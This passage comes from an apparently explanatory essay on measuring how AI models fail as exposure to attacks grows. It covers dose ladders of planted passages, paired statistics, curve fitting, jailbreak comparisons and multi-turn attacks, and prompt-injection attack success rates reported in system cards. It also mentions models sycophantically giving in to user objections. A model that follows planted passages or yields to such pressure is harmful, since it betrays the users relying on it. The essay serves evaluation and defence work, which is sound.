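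Averages can create a plateau when cases have different thresholds. If half of the cases fail at the first exposure and the other half fail only at the fiftieth, every test that stops before the fiftieth exposure will show a plateau at 50%. Averages can also hide sudden switches in individual cases.

### Building a ladder of doses

At a dose of zero, the system should face the same task without the harmful content. If the test allows repeated attempts, the control should allow the same number. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B in their original wording, without any jailbreak. An AI judge counted no successes when the model gave one response per request, but at least one success for half of the requests when it gave 100 responses to each. One of the researchers read the responses informally and put the figure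 at about 42%. An attack that succeeded on half of these requests within 100 attempts might therefore be no more effective than repeating the original requests.

Doses of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 put most of the measurements where a saturating curve is likely to bend and still go high enough to find many thresholds. Pinto required at least five doses that covered at least a fourfold range and lay on both sides of the midpoint. Only one of 25 sets of doses from an earlier study met this rule. Doses of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 could meet it too, so an evaluation meant to measure the effect of the first exposure also needs a dose of one. The top dose should be at least as high as the highest the system could plausibly encounter in use.

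Each harmful passage should replace a harmless one of the same length. The harmless passages should resemble the text the system normally processes, because repetitive filler makes the harmful passage unusually easy to find. If documents would accumulate in real use, the experimenter can let the context grow, but should then run a second series that adds the same number of harmless documents instead.

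The experimenter should also randomise where the harmful passages go and the order in which they enter the test. If the experimenter adds them in the order a search engine ranks them, the passage at dose 1 will often be the strongest distractor and each later one a little weaker, which would create early saturation by itself. One solution is to draw 32 passages and 32 positions at random for each case before the test starts, then fill more of the positions at each dose. The passages present at dose 2 stay in the same places at dose 4, so any change must come from the two new passages or from random variation in the model's answers.

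Only the amount of exposure should change from one dose to the next. Some of the stronger objections in SycEval also revealed the answer the user wanted, so a curve drawn from them mixes the effect of a stronger objection with the effect of revealing the answer. Conversations also have to be long enough to catch late failures, since some models in the *SPINE* experiment gave in only after five turns.

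The experimenter should use the same cases at every dose and publish the result for each one. Readers can then see whether a case that fails at one dose still fails at higher doses, and whether the model gives the same wrong answer. Because a model's answers vary, sampling each case a few times at each dose helps to distinguish a case that always fails from one that fails half the time.

### How many cases does it take?

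With 200 cases and a failure rate near 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/200), or 3.5 percentage points. If an experimenter uses a different set of 200 cases at each dose, the standard error of the difference between two doses is 5 points. A 95% confidence interval therefore extends about 10 points either way, so the experiment could easily miss 8 points of harm from the first exposure.

Flattening is even harder to detect, because it requires comparing two differences. To find out whether the first exposure does more harm than the second, the experimenter needs the failure rates at doses of 0, 1 and 2. The rate at dose 1 is used in both differences, so its error counts double. With 200 separate cases at each dose and all three rates near 50%, the uncertainty in the comparison grows to about 17 percentage points either way. Even if the first exposure added 15 points and the second only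 5, the experiment would usually fail to show that the curve was flattening.

Testing the same cases at every dose reduces this uncertainty. Suppose 90 of 200 cases fail at the lower dose and 110 at the higher one, a difference of 10 percentage points. Most cases probably have the same result at both doses because they are easy or hard.

| | Fails at the higher dose | Survives the higher dose |
|---|---|---|
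| Fails at the lower dose | 86 | 4 |
| Survives the lower dose | 24 | 86 |

Only the 28 cases that changed provide information about the difference between the doses. The standard error is √(28 − 20²/200)/200, or 2.5 points, and the confidence interval extends 5 points either way instead of 10. Separate sets would need about 760 cases per dose to be as precise. Pairing helps because the differences in difficulty between cases cancel out. It would not help if a case's result at one dose were independent of its result at another.

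Ratios and midpoints have no such simple formula, but a bootstrap can estimate their uncertainty. The experimenter draws 200 cases at random from the original 200, allowing repeats and keeping each case's results at all doses together, then recalculates the ratio or refits the curve. Pinto did this 10,000 times for each comparison. Some doses can have fewer usable cases than others. Pinto started with 200 items per comparison, but excluding incoherent answers left one of the main comparisons with only eight usable pairs at the dose with the fewest. An evaluation should state how many usable cases remain at every dose.

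Rare failures need a different calculation. If none of n independent cases fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, which is 1.5% for 200 cases. A system with that failure rate on every attempt would more likely than not fail at least once in 50 attempts.

### Comparing rival curves

After measuring the harm at each dose, an experimenter can fit several formulas to some of the doses and see which best predicts the harm at the rest. They might fit a straight line, a saturating curve, a Hill curve and a power law to doses of 0, 1, 4 and 16, then predict the harm at 2, 8 and 32. The predictions for 2 and 8 test where the curve bends, and the prediction for 32 tests whether it has stopped rising. A Hill curve with an adjustable ceiling has three constants, so it can pass close to four points even if it is wrong, and the held-out doses can reveal the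 error. Biroli compared jailbreak curves in this way.

In Pinto's results, the S-shaped formula chosen in advance fitted best in only one of five comparisons. Switching formulas changed the estimated shift in midpoint between chat and agent use by up to a factor of three, but the direction of the shift was the same under all five formulas. An evaluator can therefore sometimes be confident that one system is more sensitive than another without knowing by how much.

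A fitted curve can also be badly wrong when the response changes direction. For one of Pinto's steered agents, the measured effect rose to 99.5% at dose 30, then fell to about zero at dose 43, after the model's output had become incoherent. The fitted curve sloped downward, with its midpoint at dose 37. That was 20 units higher than the midpoint in chat, which made the model look far less sensitive as an agent. Using the dose where the response first crossed one half gave the opposite result, with the agent about 4 units lower than chat. Pinto excluded the case from the main conclusions. Plotting the raw points or including a formula that can rise and then fall would expose this kind of error.

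### When one dose is enough

A single low-dose test is enough if the system will only ever meet that dose, or if the result is bad enough to settle the decision. For example, if one planted passage changes 60% of a system's answers, the system is unsafe to use with untrusted documents, and testing five passages would not change that conclusion. A developer choosing a filter would still need the rest of the curve.

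A low failure rate at a dose of one is much less informative. The system might be safe, it might have a threshold at five exposures, or it might fail in 1% of attempts and face an attacker who can make hundreds.

Cisco tested 15 models with single-turn and multi-turn attacks. With multi-turn attacks, the success rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7% against GPT-5.4 and from 18.1% to 73.4% against Gemini 3 Pro, but fell by 34.7 percentage points against Nova Lite. Extra turns alone can't explain that fall, because an attack that succeeds on the first message still counts as a success at the end of the conversation. The two tests must also have differed in their attacks or scoring, so the single-turn result is not the first point on the multi-turn curve.

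A comparison at one dose can also rank attacks in the wrong order. In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested two jailbreaking methods with the same 50 requests on one small model, Vicuna-7B, then changed how many responses each method could collect.

| Method | Original test | Changed test |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 32% (one response) | 66% (five responses) |
| Rewriting | 64% (five searches, up to 25 responses in all) | 16% (one search, up to five responses) |

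Rewriting led by 32 points in the original test and trailed by 50 in the changed one. With 50 requests, each gap is uncertain by less than 20 points either way, so the choice of requests is unlikely to explain the reversal. But Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the runs. Besides reducing the number of responses, the change cut rewriting's starting points from five to one, and each revision depends on the ones before it. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of making fewer attempts from the effect of arranging them differently.

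Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting success at several numbers of attempts and stating how the attempts were arranged. Two methods that produce the same number of responses may still take different amounts of effort, since one may make many extra calls to other models. The scoring rule also has to stay fixed. In their main experiment, one group of attacks succeeded 96% of the time when any answer without a refusal phrase counted, and 2.7% when an AI judge also looked for a specific and convincing answer.

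### How developers report repeated attempts

Some developers now publish several points on the curve for prompt injection. VentureBeat compared safety documents available in spring 2026. Anthropic reported attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.8 after 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and after 1 and 200 attempts in coding and computer-use tests. OpenAI reported a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google and Meta reported no results by number of attempts.

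A more recent example, in the September 2026 card for Fable 5.1, uses a benchmark that Gray Swan, an AI security company, built from its public competitions. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that in one of these competitions, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. Gray Swan chose 1,804 attacks, covering 37 scenarios, that tended to work on more than one model. The last column of the table gives the success rate for 15 independent attempts if every case had the average first-attempt rate. For Fable 5.1, the column uses the more precise rate of 0.07%, calculated from the number of successes in the card.

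| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 15 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

The curve for Fable 5.1 is almost a straight line, so its low success rate after 15 attempts is not evidence of a plateau. The other two flatten slightly, which we would expect if some scenarios are easier to attack than others. Attempts 10 and 15 are too close together to show much about the curve's tail. Results at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 attempts would show more.

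The whole curve for Fable 5.1 is based on five successes in 7,124 runs. If the runs were independent, the success rate after 15 attempts could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.4%. The uncertainty is larger than that because the runs share only 37 scenarios. The average also combines uses with very different success rates. After 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% with other tools. VentureBeat reports an even larger difference for the older Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the same model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200.

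Anthropic reports that other developers' models had attack success rates of at least 9.2% after 15 attempts, mostly between 24% and 53%, but the test conditions were not identical. The Claude models ran with classifiers that can pass a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered in 23% of the Fable 5.1 runs. Those runs were no less safe than the rest, with one successful attack in 1,653. Other developers' models ran in their publicly available form, with or without extra safeguards. Anthropic also left out models that competitors had attacked directly, because attacks written for a particular model tend to work better on it.

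Scores from different cards are not directly comparable either, even for the same model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a 2.0% attack success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts when the model came out, compared with 4.8% in the September card. By then the benchmark had nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks, and the testing rules had changed. The first card also reported no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what a browser agent might meet, up to 2.3% of all such scenarios could still be vulnerable.

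Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the Fable 5.1 card, says that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in the card.

The attacks in the Gray Swan benchmark were fixed in advance, so an attacker could not revise them over the 15 attempts in response to the model's behaviour. Success rates rose much further in *BrowseSafe++*, where attackers could make such revisions. A card should therefore state whether the attacker could learn from failures. Willison (2026) warned that 6,000 failed attempts did not guarantee safety against someone with a more sophisticated approach. Statistically, 6,000 independent failures would put the success rate of similar attempts below about 0.05%, but they set no limit on the success rate of a better attack.
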